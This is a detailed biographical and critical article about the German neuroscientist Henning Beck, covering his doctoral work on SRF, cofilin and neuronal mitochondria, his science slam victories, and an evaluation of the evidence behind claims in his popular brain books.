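# Henning Beck: from neuroscience doctorate to science slams, popular books and public speaking

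## Biochemistry studies and doctoral research in Tübingen and Ulm

Henning Beck (born 1983) is a German biochemist and neuroscientist who explains the brain to general and business audiences. He studied in Tübingen and received his doctorate there in 2012. In 2011 and 2012 he won science slams, contests in which researchers have about ten minutes to explain their own work to a lay audience, which picks the winner. He then left the laboratory, spent time in Berkeley, California, and made a career of popular books, talks, consulting and media work, in which he now mostly compares the brain with artificial intelligence. He has since also been linked to a laboratory in Frankfurt.

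Beck finished his biochemistry studies in Tübingen in 2008. He held a scholarship from the Hertie Foundation, a private German foundation that supports brain research, and began his doctoral work at the Hertie Institute for Clinical Brain Research there. He completed it at the Institute of Physiological Chemistry in Ulm. Some short biographies leave Ulm out, perhaps because Tübingen awarded the degree. Tübingen's university library files his dissertation, *Serum Response Factor and Actin Treadmilling Influence Neuronal Mitochondrial Dynamics* (2012), under "other/external" rather than under one of the university's faculties, and dates the oral examination to 12 September 2012. The reviewer, Bernd Knöll, heads the Ulm institute, according to Ulm University's page *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*

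Beck wrote the 149-page thesis in English. The work also appeared that year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), a leading American journal, as a ten-page paper titled *Serum Response Factor (SRF)-cofilin-actin signaling axis modulates mitochondrial dynamics* (Beck, Flynn and colleagues, 2012). Beck is the first of seven authors and Knöll the last. In the life sciences, the first author usually did most of the experimental work, and the last usually heads the group.

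### From a gene switch to a cell's energy

Neurons, or nerve cells, pass on electrical and chemical signals. Each one sends its signal along a long fibre called the axon. The other cells of the nervous system, the glial cells, support and supply neurons, and some wrap axons in myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up the signal. Most of the energy for this comes from mitochondria, structures inside cells that produce ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel. ATP does not have far to travel in a small round cell, but an axon can end far from the cell body, so a neuron has to move mitochondria out along it.

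Mitochondria also change shape constantly. They fuse into long tubes and networks, and they divide into short pieces in a process called fission. When fission outpaces fusion, the cell ends up with many small mitochondria, a state called fragmentation. The protein DRP1 does much of the dividing by gathering on the outer surface of a mitochondrion and pinching it in two.

Beck investigated whether the cell's internal skeleton influences these processes. Part of that skeleton consists of actin, a protein that exists either as single units (G-actin) or as filaments (F-actin). A filament can gain units at one end while losing them at the other, which is the "treadmilling" in the thesis title. Another protein, cofilin, cuts filaments and so keeps them turning over. Cells disable cofilin by attaching a phosphate group to it, and the enzyme Slingshot reactivates it by removing the phosphate.

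Serum response factor (SRF) acts further upstream, in the cell nucleus. It is a transcription factor, a protein that binds to DNA and turns genes on or off. Many of the genes it controls relate to the cell's skeleton. Beck asked whether SRF also affects the size, inner structure and transport of a neuron's mitochondria, and through them the neuron's energy supply.

### The experiments

Beck began with mice that lacked a working Srf gene. Cross-sections of the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of axons that joins the two halves of the brain, showed abnormal mitochondria with many small bubbles inside. In neurons of the cerebral cortex, mitochondria were in the wrong places. The brain tissue also held less ATP than normal and had less capacity to make it.

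Because a fault in a whole brain may affect neurons indirectly, through other kinds of cell, Beck also examined neurons in culture. Those without SRF had clearly smaller mitochondria, which clustered near the nucleus and had inner membranes that looked disordered under the electron microscope. Fewer mitochondria moved than in normal neurons, and those that did moved more slowly, leaving few to supply the far end of the axon.

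He then restored SRF activity using SRF-VP16, a version of SRF that stays permanently active because it carries a piece of a viral protein. In neurons that lacked SRF, it returned the size, structure and movement of the mitochondria to the level of the controls. It also made the mitochondria in normal neurons join into large networks and travel faster. Control experiments indicated that the effect was specific to mitochondria among the cell's structures and to SRF among transcription factors. This rescue is much better evidence of SRF's role than the damage alone, since almost any serious defect could make a neuron's mitochondria look unhealthy. However, Beck had measured the ATP shortage in brain tissue and carried out the rescue in cultured neurons, so the recovery of shape and movement does not by itself establish that the energy supply recovered.

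To find out how SRF affects mitochondria, Beck altered the balance between single actin units and actin filaments. Shifting it towards single units fragmented the mitochondria, much as the absence of SRF did. When he increased the amount of filament, the mitochondria grew larger and collected in filament-rich regions, above all in the growth cone, the moving tip of a growing nerve fibre.

Experiments with cofilin linked SRF to mitochondrial size. In neurons without SRF, Beck introduced a cofilin mutant that is always active, and both the size of the mitochondria and the growth of the nerve fibres returned to normal. Extra Slingshot, which activates the cell's own cofilin, did the same. Active cofilin can therefore compensate for missing SRF. A permanently inactive cofilin shrank the mitochondria of normal neurons and blocked the enlargement that SRF-VP16 otherwise produced. This last result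 suggests that SRF affects mitochondrial size through cofilin, since disabling cofilin should otherwise have left SRF's effect largely intact.

From this, Beck proposed that SRF indirectly activates cofilin, which then cuts actin filaments. The short pieces can act as seeds for new filaments, so in Beck's account the cutting ultimately increases F-actin rather than reducing it, and this makes mitochondria larger and better distributed. Much of the evidence comes from neurons that Beck engineered to produce large amounts of an altered protein. Such experiments are less good at showing how much of an effect occurs in an ordinary cell than at showing what a protein can do.

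The thesis also examines Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder in which a faulty form of the protein huntingtin damages neurons. In cell cultures, the faulty protein fragments mitochondria, and SRF-VP16 protected them. In mice with mutant huntingtin, Beck found less SRF than normal in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. The two findings fit together, but they are some distance from a treatment. The protection occurred in cell cultures, the shortage of SRF in mice could just as easily be a consequence of the disease as a cause, and neither result comes from patients. Beck wrote only that the findings might become important for a new understanding of the disease. SRF's role in Huntington's disease was later the subject of a Strasbourg doctoral thesis by Awada (2021), *Rôle du facteur de transcription SRF dans le mécanisme pathogénique*.

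### How the finding has fared

Five years after the PNAS paper, Rehklau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2017) tested cofilin more directly in *Cofilin1-dependent actin dynamics control DRP1-mediated mitochondrial fission*. They removed cofilin1, the main form of cofilin outside muscle, from the fibroblasts (connective-tissue cells) of mouse embryos. The share of cells with fragmented mitochondria almost tripled, and mitochondria were on average 45 percent smaller and 62 percent more numerous. A second method of removing cofilin1 gave the same result, while the loss of ADF, a closely related protein, changed nothing. Normal cofilin1 or a permanently active mutant repaired the damage, but a permanently inactive mutant did not. These results agree well with what Beck had seen in neurons.

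In fibroblasts without cofilin1, the ratio of actin filaments to single actin units nearly doubled. Rehklau and colleagues suspected that this surplus of filaments was shrinking the mitochondria, and tested the idea with two drugs. Jasplakinolide, which stabilises filaments, shrank the mitochondria of normal fibroblasts to roughly 40 percent of their starting size within eight minutes. Cytochalasin D, which stops filaments from growing, made the mitochondria larger again in cells without cofilin1. The filaments thus caused the problem in the fibroblasts, although they had helped in Beck's neurons.

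| Intervention or measurement | Beck's thesis (neurons and brain tissue) | Rehklau and colleagues (fibroblasts) |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently active cofilin | Restored mitochondrial size in neurons without SRF | Restored mitochondria in cells without cofilin1 |
| Permanently inactive cofilin | Shrank mitochondria in normal neurons | Did not restore mitochondria in cells without cofilin1 |
| More, or more stable, filaments | Larger mitochondria | Fragmented mitochondria |
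| Fewer filaments | Fragmented mitochondria | Larger mitochondria in cells without cofilin1 |
| ATP | Lower in brains without SRF | Unchanged in cells without cofilin1 |

Some of the conflict is only apparent. Rehklau and colleagues gave cytochalasin D to cells that had too much filament, and reducing a surplus towards normal differs from removing filament from a neuron that has no surplus. Both results would follow if either too much or too little filament harms mitochondria.

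The jasplakinolide result is harder to explain away, because those fibroblasts were normal at the start. Filament turnover may matter more than quantity. The drug locks filaments in place, while Beck's chain of events depends on cutting and regrowth, and a cell can hold plenty of filament with or without constant renewal. The type of cell seems to matter as well. Latrunculin B, a drug that keeps actin units from joining filaments, made mitochondria smaller in Beck's cultured neurons but longer in a line of human bone-cancer cells, and it had no clear effect in unstressed mouse fibroblasts. Because the results vary so much, neither experiment refutes the other, but they can't both describe a general rule. Independent evidence supports the claim that active cofilin protects mitochondria from fragmentation, but the claim that it does so by producing more filament has not held up outside neurons,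 since losing cofilin1 raised the proportion of filament in fibroblasts.

Rehklau and colleagues also found that, without cofilin1, more DRP1 gathered on the mitochondria. When they reduced the amount of DRP1, the number of cells with fragmented mitochondria fell by half, so excess fission accounts for much of the effect.

In their measurements, the fragmented mitochondria produced as much ATP as normal ones, and the cells' oxygen consumption stayed the same, so small mitochondria are not always weak. A neuron may be more vulnerable than a fibroblast because it has to supply a long axon, but the ATP shortage in Beck's mice may also have had a cause other than fragmentation. SRF controls many genes, so cofilin may not fully explain the shortage. In the heart, SRF even acts on genes for energy production. According to the review *Mitochondrial remodeling in heart failure with reduced ejection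 fraction*, it promotes them in newborn mice and inhibits them in adult hearts. Its effect in one tissue at one age is therefore a poor guide to its effect in other tissues or at other ages.

A more recent review, *Cofilin(s) and Mitochondria* (Kovaleva, Gainullin and colleagues, 2025), describes cofilin mainly as a promoter of fission. In the studies it covers, cofilin moves to the mitochondria and brings DRP1 with it, and cells with less cofilin divide their mitochondria less. Both Beck and Rehklau's group observed the opposite. Much of the evidence that cofilin moves to mitochondria comes from cells that researchers had already pushed towards death, which may explain part of the difference. The review also notes conflicting data.

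They also explain why cofilin could work in both directions. It cuts filaments best at about one cofilin molecule per 800 actin units. At higher concentrations it stabilises filaments and can start new ones. The outcome of each experiment may therefore depend on the dose, which is a problem for studies, including Beck's, that rely on cells with extra cofilin. The dose effect is also a reason for caution about Huntington's disease, which Kovaleva and colleagues list among the disorders with abnormal cofilin activity. They describe how, in stressed neurons, active cofilin and actin can clump into rods that upset the distribution of mitochondria. The rods may protect a cell for a while by saving ATP but harm it later.

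One newer observation fits Beck's model better. *Roles of DRP1 and the fission protein interactome*, a review, reports that actin takes part in fusion as well as fission, and researchers who filmed living cells saw filaments form bridges between mitochondria that were about to merge. More filament could therefore produce larger mitochondria, at least in some cells and at some moments. Researchers now regularly study the link between cofilin, actin and mitochondrial shape, which Beck and his co-authors helped to establish, but they have not settled its direction.

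### The scope of his expertise

This training makes Beck a specialist in the cell biology of neurons. He can speak from his own research about how a nerve cell distributes its mitochondria, how its cytoskeleton turns over and how a transcription factor influences both. His first authorship of a paper in a major journal is solid evidence of this expertise. Later disputes over the mechanism don't weaken that evidence, because specialists still disagree about the question.

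The subject is narrow, however. Beck's doctoral experiments used mice, brain tissue and cultured cells. They involved no human participants, no computer models and no tests of memory, attention or behaviour. Human cognition and learning belong largely to psychology and to branches of neuroscience that use quite different methods, such as behavioural tests and brain imaging, and machine learning is a field of computer science. A doctorate in cell biology prepares its holder well to read research in those fields critically, but does not make him an expert in them. Beck's statements about how people think and learn, or how an AI system works, therefore need support from other people's studies.

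## Winning the science slams of 2011 and 2012

Beck was still working on his thesis in Ulm when he began competing in science slams. Alexander Deppert founded the format in Germany in 2006 and modelled it on the poetry slam, where performers compete with their own texts, according to OeAD (2025), Austria's agency for international education. The first slam took place in Darmstadt. Another began independently in 2008, according to the organisers' page *What is science slam?*. By September 2012 more than fifty German cities had slams, and the format had spread as far as Russia and Chile, the computer scientist Jens Dittrich reported in Forschung & Lehre (2012), a German magazine for academics.

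Dittrich, who had competed successfully himself, describes a typical evening in a lecture hall, cinema, theatre or concert hall. Going first is a disadvantage, so an experienced slammer known as the "sacrificial lamb" opens with a talk that does not count. The contestants, mostly young researchers, then speak in an order drawn by lot. After ten minutes, the host interrupts and asks the audience whether the speaker may have a little longer. The audience votes after each talk or at the end, for example with score cards or applause, and the winner receives a "golden brain".

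### The 2011 contest on health research

Germany's research ministry gives each of its "science years" a theme. In 2011 the theme was health research, and the ministry funded a national science slam on the subject, organised by the science centre Haus der Wissenschaft Braunschweig. According to the centre's press release *Science Slam im Wissenschaftsjahr 2011* (2011), issued five days before the final, 23 young researchers competed in Aachen, Braunschweig, Freiburg and Leipzig between July and October. Eight of them, two from each region, qualified for the final in Berlin on 8 November, including one who had won over the Aachen audience with wine and a steak.

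Beck qualified from the southern region with "Speed up your Mind – Wie das Gehirn Geistesblitze beschleunigt" ("how the brain speeds up flashes of inspiration"), a title he later reused for a book. According to the press release, the talk would explain how insulation lets nerve pathways carry impulses at up to 400 kilometres per hour.

The evidence that Beck won the final is weaker than the evidence that he took part. His agency, London Speaker Bureau, calls him the national winner, but it has a commercial interest because it sells his talks. An independent report, Bernstein Center Freiburg's *Third Place in National Health Science Slam*, confirms the date and the contest but does not name the winner. It covers Sarah Jarvis, the Freiburg doctoral student who came third. The organisers did name the previous year's winner in Haus der Wissenschaft Braunschweig's *Energy Slam* (2010), which reports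 that Martin Buchholz won the final with 47 of 48 possible points.

Still, the claim is probably true. Seven other finalists, the organisers and a ministry would know if it were false, and a news report confirms the agency's other claim about slams, that Beck became German champion a year later.

### The German final in Karlsruhe

Kate Hairsine (2012) reported on the contest for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle in *Science Slam 2012*. Seven researchers competed before about a thousand people in a sold-out hall. Their subjects included the classification of lizards in Panama and the verdicts of German employment tribunals. Beck won with a talk on how helper cells in the brain support communication between neurons. The engineer Peter Westerhoff came second with a talk on artificial joints that measure the load they carry.

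The final probably took place on Friday 9 November 2012, the date Forschung & Lehre had announced in September. Hairsine dates it to Friday 2 November, but in her report, published on Monday 12 November, she wrote that it took place "on the weekend". She would hardly have described an event ten days earlier that way.

This contest was separate from the science-year slam, which continued in 2012 on the theme of sustainability. The science-year slam's final was due to take place in Berlin on 27 November, according to the ministry's press service for the science year (Wissenschaftsjahr, 2012).

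After his win, Beck told Hairsine it was "incredible" to present on stage scientific content that is normally so difficult to communicate. He saw slams as a first step in forcing scientists out of their ivory towers, and thought every scientist needs to be able to explain his work. "We are doing our research for the people," he said. Westerhoff said he enjoyed hearing at slams about subjects, such as politics or molecular chemistry, on which he would never pick up a scientific paper.

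### How myelin speeds up a signal

The inside of a resting neuron has a negative voltage relative to the outside. When the voltage at one point on the axon rises far enough, channels in the membrane open and positively charged sodium ions flow in. Some of this charge spreads along the inside of the axon and raises the voltage of the next stretch until the channels there open too. In a bare axon, this has to happen along the whole fibre, which is slow because much of the current leaks out through the membrane or goes into charging it.

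Myelin reduces both losses. It covers the axon in many layers but leaves narrow gaps, called nodes of Ranvier. Current runs quickly through the insulated stretch to the next gap, where densely packed sodium channels renew the signal. The signal therefore seems to jump from gap to gap. Physiologists call this saltatory conduction, from the Latin word for leaping.

The advertised 400 kilometres per hour is about 111 metres per second, so a signal covers one metre in about 9 milliseconds. A thin uninsulated fibre conducts at roughly 1 metre per second, so the same distance takes about a second.

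Thickening an axon also makes it faster, but is much less effective than insulating it. In a bare fibre, speed rises only with roughly the square root of the diameter, so a fibre would need to be about 111², or some 12,000, times as thick to conduct 111 times faster. An axon a thousandth of a millimetre across would have to be 12 millimetres across. Squid use very thick bare axons for their escape reflex, but a squid axon half a millimetre thick reaches only about 25 metres per second. In a myelinated fibre, speed rises roughly in proportion to diameter, so a fibre about a fiftieth of a millimetre thick can reach the speed in Beck's announcement.

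The figure is therefore correct as an upper limit, but it applies to the thickest fibres in the body, such as those that run between the spinal cord and the muscles. Most axons inside the brain are far thinner, and many conduct at only a few metres per second. The title of the talk is also a pun, since *Geistesblitz*, the German word for a flash of inspiration, literally means "mind lightning". An idea involves a great many neurons and the junctions between them, so its speed is not the speed of a signal along one axon.

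Part of a version of the talk survives in *Science Slam als Übung für klassische Referate/Vorträge* (2013), teaching material from the German school-television service Planet Schule. This version comes from a televised slam that Beck entered before finishing his doctorate. He used two boxers to explain how the body transmits pain, and marked the move to emotions by walking to the other end of the stage, without announcing it.

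Pain is one of the slower signals. The sharp first pain of a stubbed toe travels along thinly insulated fibres. The dull ache arrives noticeably later because it travels along bare ones.

Planet Schule found Beck's opening not especially original but praised it for greeting the audience, introducing him and his research, and stating the subject in plain words almost in one breath. He closed by thanking the organiser, "Falko", remarking that he had thought himself quite good too, and hoping that people had understood a little. He lost to a physicist who explained particle accelerators with soft toys. Falko was probably Falko Brinkmann, whom ChemistryViews' *First Science Slam in Karlsruhe* identifies as the organiser and host there, so Beck may have lost in the same city where he later became German champion.

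### How close the talk was to his research

Slammers are supposed to present their own research, but Beck's thesis was about mitochondria, not myelin. In the televised version, he said that he was finishing a doctorate in Ulm on the biology of nerve cells and therefore wanted to talk about how the brain passes on impulses so fast. He linked the talk to his doctorate through their broad subject area, not through any experiment of his. Hairsine describes the winning talk in Karlsruhe as a presentation of "his research" on helper cells. It may well have been another version of the same talk, since the cells that make myelin are helper cells. But the description does not fit the thesis, whose main experiments were on neurons.

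Beck's thesis and his talk are connected. Bernd Knöll's group, in which Beck worked, had also studied how SRF in neurons affects the maturing of the glial cells that make myelin in the brain. Both the thesis and the talk also concern energy. After a signal has passed, the neuron uses ATP from its mitochondria to pump the sodium back out. Because sodium enters a myelinated axon mainly at the gaps in the myelin, insulation saves energy as well as time.

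Whether this was enough depends on how strictly one reads the rules. Hairsine writes that participants must present their own research, while Dittrich asks only for a research field of one's own, a standard Beck easily met. Still, most of the talk was textbook neuroscience, much of it decades old, and the audience applauded his explanation more than any discovery. Beck was already explaining other people's research, which he would later do for a living.

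### Entertainment and content

Critics have long complained that science slams put jokes before science. In 2015, Klaue called the format a "mixture of populism, hubris, and witlessness." Niemann, Bittner and colleagues quoted the remark in *Science Slams as Edutainment* (2020). They noted that both sides of the debate had argued mostly without data, and set out to collect some.

Dittrich gives seven reasons for holding science slams: they train speakers, make science understandable, carry ideas between disciplines and into industry, give publications more impact, attract future students, and are fun. Most of these benefits go to researchers and universities. Brinkmann likewise told ChemistryViews that companies were sending head-hunters to slams. Only the claim that slams make science understandable directly addresses the critics' complaint, and Dittrich offers no measurements to support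 it. He also concedes that ten minutes is enough to convey only the essence of a subject, and too short to teach outsiders the basics they would need to understand a specialist's questions.

Niemann and colleagues studied three slams with twenty talks in all: the 2016 German final and a "best of" evening in Darmstadt, and an ordinary slam in Karlsruhe in 2017. They collected 469 questionnaires, interviewed 18 of the speakers and had a few spectators wear glasses that recorded where they looked.

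Among the slam audience, 63 percent said entertainment was a very important reason for coming, while only 23 percent said the same of learning something. Visitors to a TEDx event, part of a series of public talks with a more uniform style, cared much more about learning. The slam audience had an average age of 31, and more than half had a university degree, so it was not very representative of the public.

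The speakers leaned more towards content. Nine put it ahead of entertainment, four called entertainment the defining feature of a slam, and five did not rank the two. One of the four regretted that the content sometimes suffered because of the fun.

When spectators rated the talks, a median of 84 percent called the entertainment value good or very good, and 72 percent said the same of the information. Entertainment scored higher in eleven of the twenty talks and information in eight, so spectators generally did not find amusing talks uninformative. But the audience was mostly hearing about unfamiliar subjects, so a clear explanation with a mistake in it could score as well as a correct one.

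The glasses gave a more direct measure, but Niemann and colleagues could compare viewing times for only six talks, with one spectator for each. In five of them, the spectator spent longer looking at scientific material on the slides than at jokes and decoration. One of these talks was by the physicist Reinhard Remfort, who became German champion the year after Beck. His spectator spent 9.5 percent of the talk looking at scientific material and 5.7 percent looking at material meant only to entertain. However, the scientific material was on screen for 60 percent of the talk and the entertaining material for 46 percent. The spectator therefore looked at the science for about 16 percent of the time it was visible and at the entertainment for about 12 percent, a much smaller relative difference. That difference could also mean that diagrams take longer to read than jokes.

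Niemann and colleagues found no evidence for the critics' claim. Their study counts against the idea that slam talks contain little science but, as they acknowledge, it did not test what spectators learned. They suggest interviewing spectators straight after a talk to find out.

Link and colleagues (2025) later came closer to measuring an effect by surveying audiences in Marburg before and after slams on climate mobility, the movement of people in response to climate change. The audiences' stated agreement with the accounts that the speakers had discussed changed significantly over the evening. According to *Science with a spotlight*, SciComm Bites' summary of the paper, it moved towards more nuanced and evidence-based views.

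Link and colleagues also point out that audiences judge a speaker partly by how trustworthy he seems in person. This makes accuracy important, but the vote does little to enforce it. The organisers of the 2012 science-year contest asked the audience to score each talk for clarity and entertainment value, so a speaker who wrongly applied the speed of a leg nerve to the whole brain would probably not have lost a point.

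## The books on the brain, from neuromyths to better thinking

Beck's first book, *Biologie des Geistesblitzes – speed up your mind!*, shares its title with his slam talk. It explains how neurons and their helper cells work together, then turns to creativity. The book's description in *Henning Beck*, a list by the bookseller Bookbot, calls the brain a heap of vain, lazy cells that constantly miscalculate and still make people creative. A few years later, Beck (2017) devoted a whole book, *Irren ist nützlich*, to that idea.

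| Book | First edition | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| *Biologie des Geistesblitzes* ("biology of the flash of inspiration") | Springer, 2013 | Nerve cells and creativity |
| *Hirnrissig* ("harebrained") | Hanser, 2014 | Neuromyths |
| *Faszinierendes Gehirn* ("fascinating brain") | Springer, 2016 | An illustrated guide to nerve cells |
| *Irren ist nützlich* ("erring is useful") | Hanser, 2017; in English as *Scatterbrain*, 2019 | The benefits of mental weaknesses |
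| *Das neue Lernen heißt Verstehen* ("the new learning means understanding") | Ullstein, 2020 | Learning and understanding |
| *12 Gesetze der Dummheit* ("12 laws of stupidity") | Econ, 2023 | Thinking errors in politics and society |
| *Besser denken* ("better thinking") | 2025 | Focus, understanding and decisions |

*Hirnrissig* was published in 2014. Hanser, its publisher, gives that year on its page for the book and quotes reviews broadcast that August and September, so the lists that date it to 2015 must be wrong.

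### Brain jogging and other neuromyths

*Hirnrissig* covers what Beck calls the 20.5 biggest neuromyths, or widespread false beliefs about the brain. They include the ideas that people use only ten percent of their brains, that certain foods make them clever, and that logic sits in the left half of the brain and art in the right.

The myth about the two halves of the brain exaggerates a real difference. In most people, producing speech relies mainly on the left half. But logic and art each use both halves, and people don't divide into left-brained and right-brained types. In 2013, Jared Nielsen and colleagues looked for such types in brain scans of 1,011 people aged 7 to 29. Some connections were stronger on one side, but they found no one whose left or right network was stronger overall.

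Beck argued against another of the myths, brain jogging, in *The brain* (2016), an interview with the magazine of the German testing company TÜV NORD. He said many people download a program and train their brains as they would train for a sport. He thinks the comparison fails because the brain is much more adaptable and interactive. He recommended physical exercise, which improves the blood supply, and above all meeting and talking to other people.

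His conclusion is largely right, but his reason doesn't establish it, because an adaptable organ might well respond to training. The difficulty is that the gains rarely carry over to other tasks. Adrian Owen and colleagues tested this in 2010 with 11,430 people who trained online for six weeks. Participants got better at the exercises but not at unpractised tasks, even closely related ones. A possible exception comes from a large American trial, in which older adults who had practised one kind of rapid visual task were less likely to have dementia ten years later.

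Exercise is also a less reliable replacement for brain jogging than Beck suggested. When Luis Ciria and colleagues reanalysed 109 trials with healthy people in 2023, they found a small benefit for thinking, which became negligible once they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Exercise has many other benefits, but as a way to think better it has some of the same problems as brain jogging.

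The review extracts that Hanser chose to print are favourable. In the psychology magazine *Gehirn und Geist*, Steve Ayan wrote that Beck exposed the errors vividly and with good humour, and recommended the book to smart alecks and anyone who wants to become one.

### The argument that forgetting is useful

Beck begins *Irren ist nützlich* by asking readers to start with 1,000, then add 10, 1,000, 50, 1,000, 30, 1,000 and 10. Many people arrive at 5,000, but the answer is 4,100. He calls the brain a mistake weighing about 1.5 kilograms and congratulates readers on owning one. In fourteen chapters on subjects such as forgetting, boredom, distraction and perfectionism, he argues that most of these apparent weaknesses contain a strength.

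In the chapter on forgetting, for example, Beck compares the hippocampus to a changing room. The brain holds new information there on trial for seconds or hours, much as shoppers try on trousers before buying them. During sleep, if not before, it selects what to store permanently. Information is most likely to be kept if it is new, seems likely to be useful and differs clearly from earlier experience.

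Most other things get lost, even things people see every day. In an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, only one of 85 participants could draw the Apple logo correctly, and fewer than half could pick it out from slightly altered versions. Beck concludes that memory of a thing weakens the more often people encounter it, and that the brain sacrifices detail to grasp the whole. The experiment doesn't establish either claim. Most people have never needed to know which side the bite is on, so they may never have stored that detail, rather than forgotten it. The drawings also could not show whether a poor memory for detail made anyone better at seeing the whole.

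In a second experiment, participants looked at pictures of tools and animals. A few minutes later they saw more pictures, but this time they received a small electric shock when they looked at animals. The next day they remembered the animals that had come with a shock, and also many they had seen before the shocks began. Beck infers that the brain puts a kind of bookmark in information that seems unimportant, and can return to it if it turns out to matter. Other researchers have tried to reproduce the effect, with mixed results.

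In the experiment closest to his central claim, participants memorised a list of words from four categories: furniture, means of transport, vegetables and animals. Shortly afterwards, they learned to type a sequence on four keys. They did not know that the words and the keys followed the same pattern, with furniture corresponding to key 1, transport to key 2, vegetables to key 3 and animals to key 4. A list beginning "table, carrot, bus, dog" would match the sequence 1-3-2-4. Participants learned the key sequence especially fast when the patterns matched. Twelve hours later, those who had forgotten more of the words were better at typing it.

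Beck attributes this to the instability of new memories. A memory that has not yet settled can pass on its structure to another, but is also easier to lose. Sorting things too early makes it harder to combine them in new ways. In Beck's example of a tax return, someone who files a restaurant bill under "unnecessary expenses" will find it again quickly, but may not think to use it later to work out what a colleague liked to eat.

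The link between forgetting words and mastering keys is weak evidence on its own, because learning the keys may have pushed out the words. However, Beck's description matches an experiment that Neechi Mosha and Edwin Robertson published in 2016, which also tested the cause. When they stabilised the first memory before the second task, the advantage disappeared, so an unstable memory seems to help people transfer a pattern from one task to another.

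Beck's practical advice is to take breaks, partly as a way of letting details go. After reading the newspaper at breakfast, he leaves his phone alone on the train and lets himself be a little bored. There is good evidence for taking breaks too, though it doesn't quite fit his theory, because it shows that rest helps people keep details. Michaela Dewar and colleagues found in 2012 that older people remembered more of a story a week later if they had rested for ten minutes after hearing it than if they had played a simple computer game.

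### Benefit or side effect

A weakness can be a side effect of a useful ability without being useful itself. Fast cars use a lot of fuel, for example, but drivers would gladly have the speed without the fuel bill. To show that erring is useful, Beck would need cases in which people lose something valuable when they stop making the error.

New memories come closest to meeting this test, since stabilising them removed the benefit. But the benefit came from their instability, and the words that participants had forgotten twelve hours later look more like a drawback of that instability than a source of the benefit.

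False memories also seem to be a side effect of flexible memory. In 2017, Alexis Carpenter and Daniel Schacter showed people pairs of scenes that shared an element and asked them to infer how the other elements were connected. People who made the connection were more likely to mix up details of the two scenes afterwards. The same flexible recombination produced both the correct inference and the false memory. This is good evidence for Beck's view that such errors belong to a memory that does more than store data, though the errors themselves were not useful.

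The evidence that distraction helps is weaker. In 2012, Benjamin Baird and colleagues gave people a creative problem and then a break. Those who spent the break on an easy task, which lets the mind wander, improved more when they returned to the problem than those who had a demanding task or rested. Samuel Murray and colleagues later failed to reproduce the benefit in two experiments. Mind wandering also differs from being interrupted, and Beck's own advice implies that distraction is not useful in general. He told TÜV NORD that people who are interrupted every ten minutes lose their sense of what is important and make more mistakes, and he recommended working on one subject for two hours with no smartphone or tablet nearby.

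Beck relies on a plausible story about time. He writes that people with an exact inner clock could not jump so quickly between memories and would be trapped in a static memory. It is hard to see why, since a diary has exact dates and its owner can still open it at any page. People might misjudge time because of how they store memories and gain nothing from it.

Nick Haslam, a psychologist who reviewed the English edition for *Australian Book Review*, had a similar objection. In *Nick Haslam reviews Scatterbrain*, he called Beck's conclusions "almost Panglossian", after the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that everything is for the best. He noted that some chapters show how a weakness contains a strength, while others only describe the weakness. He also thought the book covered too much too quickly, and that Beck seemed unsure whether he was writing an owner's manual, a self-help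 guide or an argument about human rationality.

Haslam also objected to the label "neuroscience". He estimated that perhaps half of the science in the book was older psychology, which examines mind and behaviour without looking at the brain. The chapter on forgetting supports his point. Beck refers to seven studies there, but as he describes them, only one measured brain activity. The others tested what people could draw, recognise, remember or type. Their findings lie outside the cell biology in which Beck trained, though that doesn't make them less reliable.

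Haslam also disliked Beck's habit of describing brain regions as if they were little people competing inside the skull. Beck's comparison with a changing room has some of the same problem. It makes the idea easy to remember, but a shopper knows what she wants from a pair of trousers, and the comparison doesn't explain how a group of cells could tell which information will be useful.

Even so, Haslam considered the book a fine example of its genre and praised its clear explanations, good analogies and steady use of recent research. April Mangion, a trainee counselling psychologist, was more enthusiastic in *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. In *Finding patterns* (2020), she compared the book to an engaging lecture and thought it would suit both beginners and readers who knew some neuroscience. She noticed that Beck recommends both distraction and removing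 distractions, but counted this in his favour. She valued the book for explaining how people think and did not expect definite answers from it.

### Learning and understanding

In *Das neue Lernen heißt Verstehen*, Beck expands on the distinction between learning and understanding from the second chapter of *Irren ist nützlich*. By learning, he means taking in facts and associations, which people can lose. By understanding, he means seeing how things are connected, which lets people use their knowledge in new situations. As an example, he told TÜV NORD that someone can learn foreign vocabulary by heart and still be unable to hold a conversation.

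In *Lernen & Verstehen*, a handout for his talks, Beck explains the biology of ordinary learning in four steps. The front of the brain takes in important information consciously, and the hippocampus holds it for a while. During sleep, the hippocampus reactivates the most important information of the day and passes it to the cerebral cortex. The cortex then changes its structure, which makes the information easier to recall, but the information lasts only if people keep using it.

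Beck thinks that a single thought has no fixed location. He compares the brain to an orchestra, in which the music comes from musicians playing together and the same musicians can play many pieces. No single "grandmother cell" becomes active when someone thinks of their grandmother. The comparison is a good introduction to how networks of neurons represent things, although individual cells can be more specialised than it suggests. In 2005, researchers recording from the brains of epilepsy patients found neurons that responded to many pictures of one famous person and hardly at all to pictures of others. Each person probably activates many such cells, so Beck is right that no thought depends on just one.

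Beck's favourite example of understanding is his neighbour's two-year-old son, who looked up in the hallway one day and said, "Oh, a smoke detector." Beck doubts that the boy's parents had shown him 100,000 of them. He told TÜV NORD that the boy had seen one once and understood immediately. Beck said he wanted to know how the brain makes a connection it never forgets. He called this ability "fast mapping", psychologists' term for the way young children link a new word to an object after very little experience.

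But fast mapping is less durable than he suggests. Jessica Horst and Larissa Samuelson tested it in 2008 with two-year-olds, the same age as Beck's neighbour. The children were good at working out which unfamiliar object a new word referred to, but five minutes later most could not pick it out. They needed more help or repetition to keep the word. Beck also didn't know how often the boy had heard about smoke detectors before that day in the hallway.

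A child's quick grasp of everyday objects is also poor evidence about how schools should teach. Virtuelle Akademie's *Wie Wissen aufgebaut wird und warum es sich schwierig anfühlt*, a set of course slides on learning, distinguishes abilities that people acquire without formal teaching, such as speaking and recognising faces, from cultural skills such as reading, mathematics and programming, which take conscious effort. Pupils benefit greatly from explicit instruction in the cultural skills.

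Much of Beck's advice has better support than this example. In the handout, he tells teachers to begin with a question or a puzzle, concentrate on the underlying idea and space out learning with breaks. Hundreds of experiments have shown that people remember more when they spread practice over time than when they do it all at once. But spacing works for lists of words as well as for ideas, so it doesn't depend on his distinction between learning and understanding.

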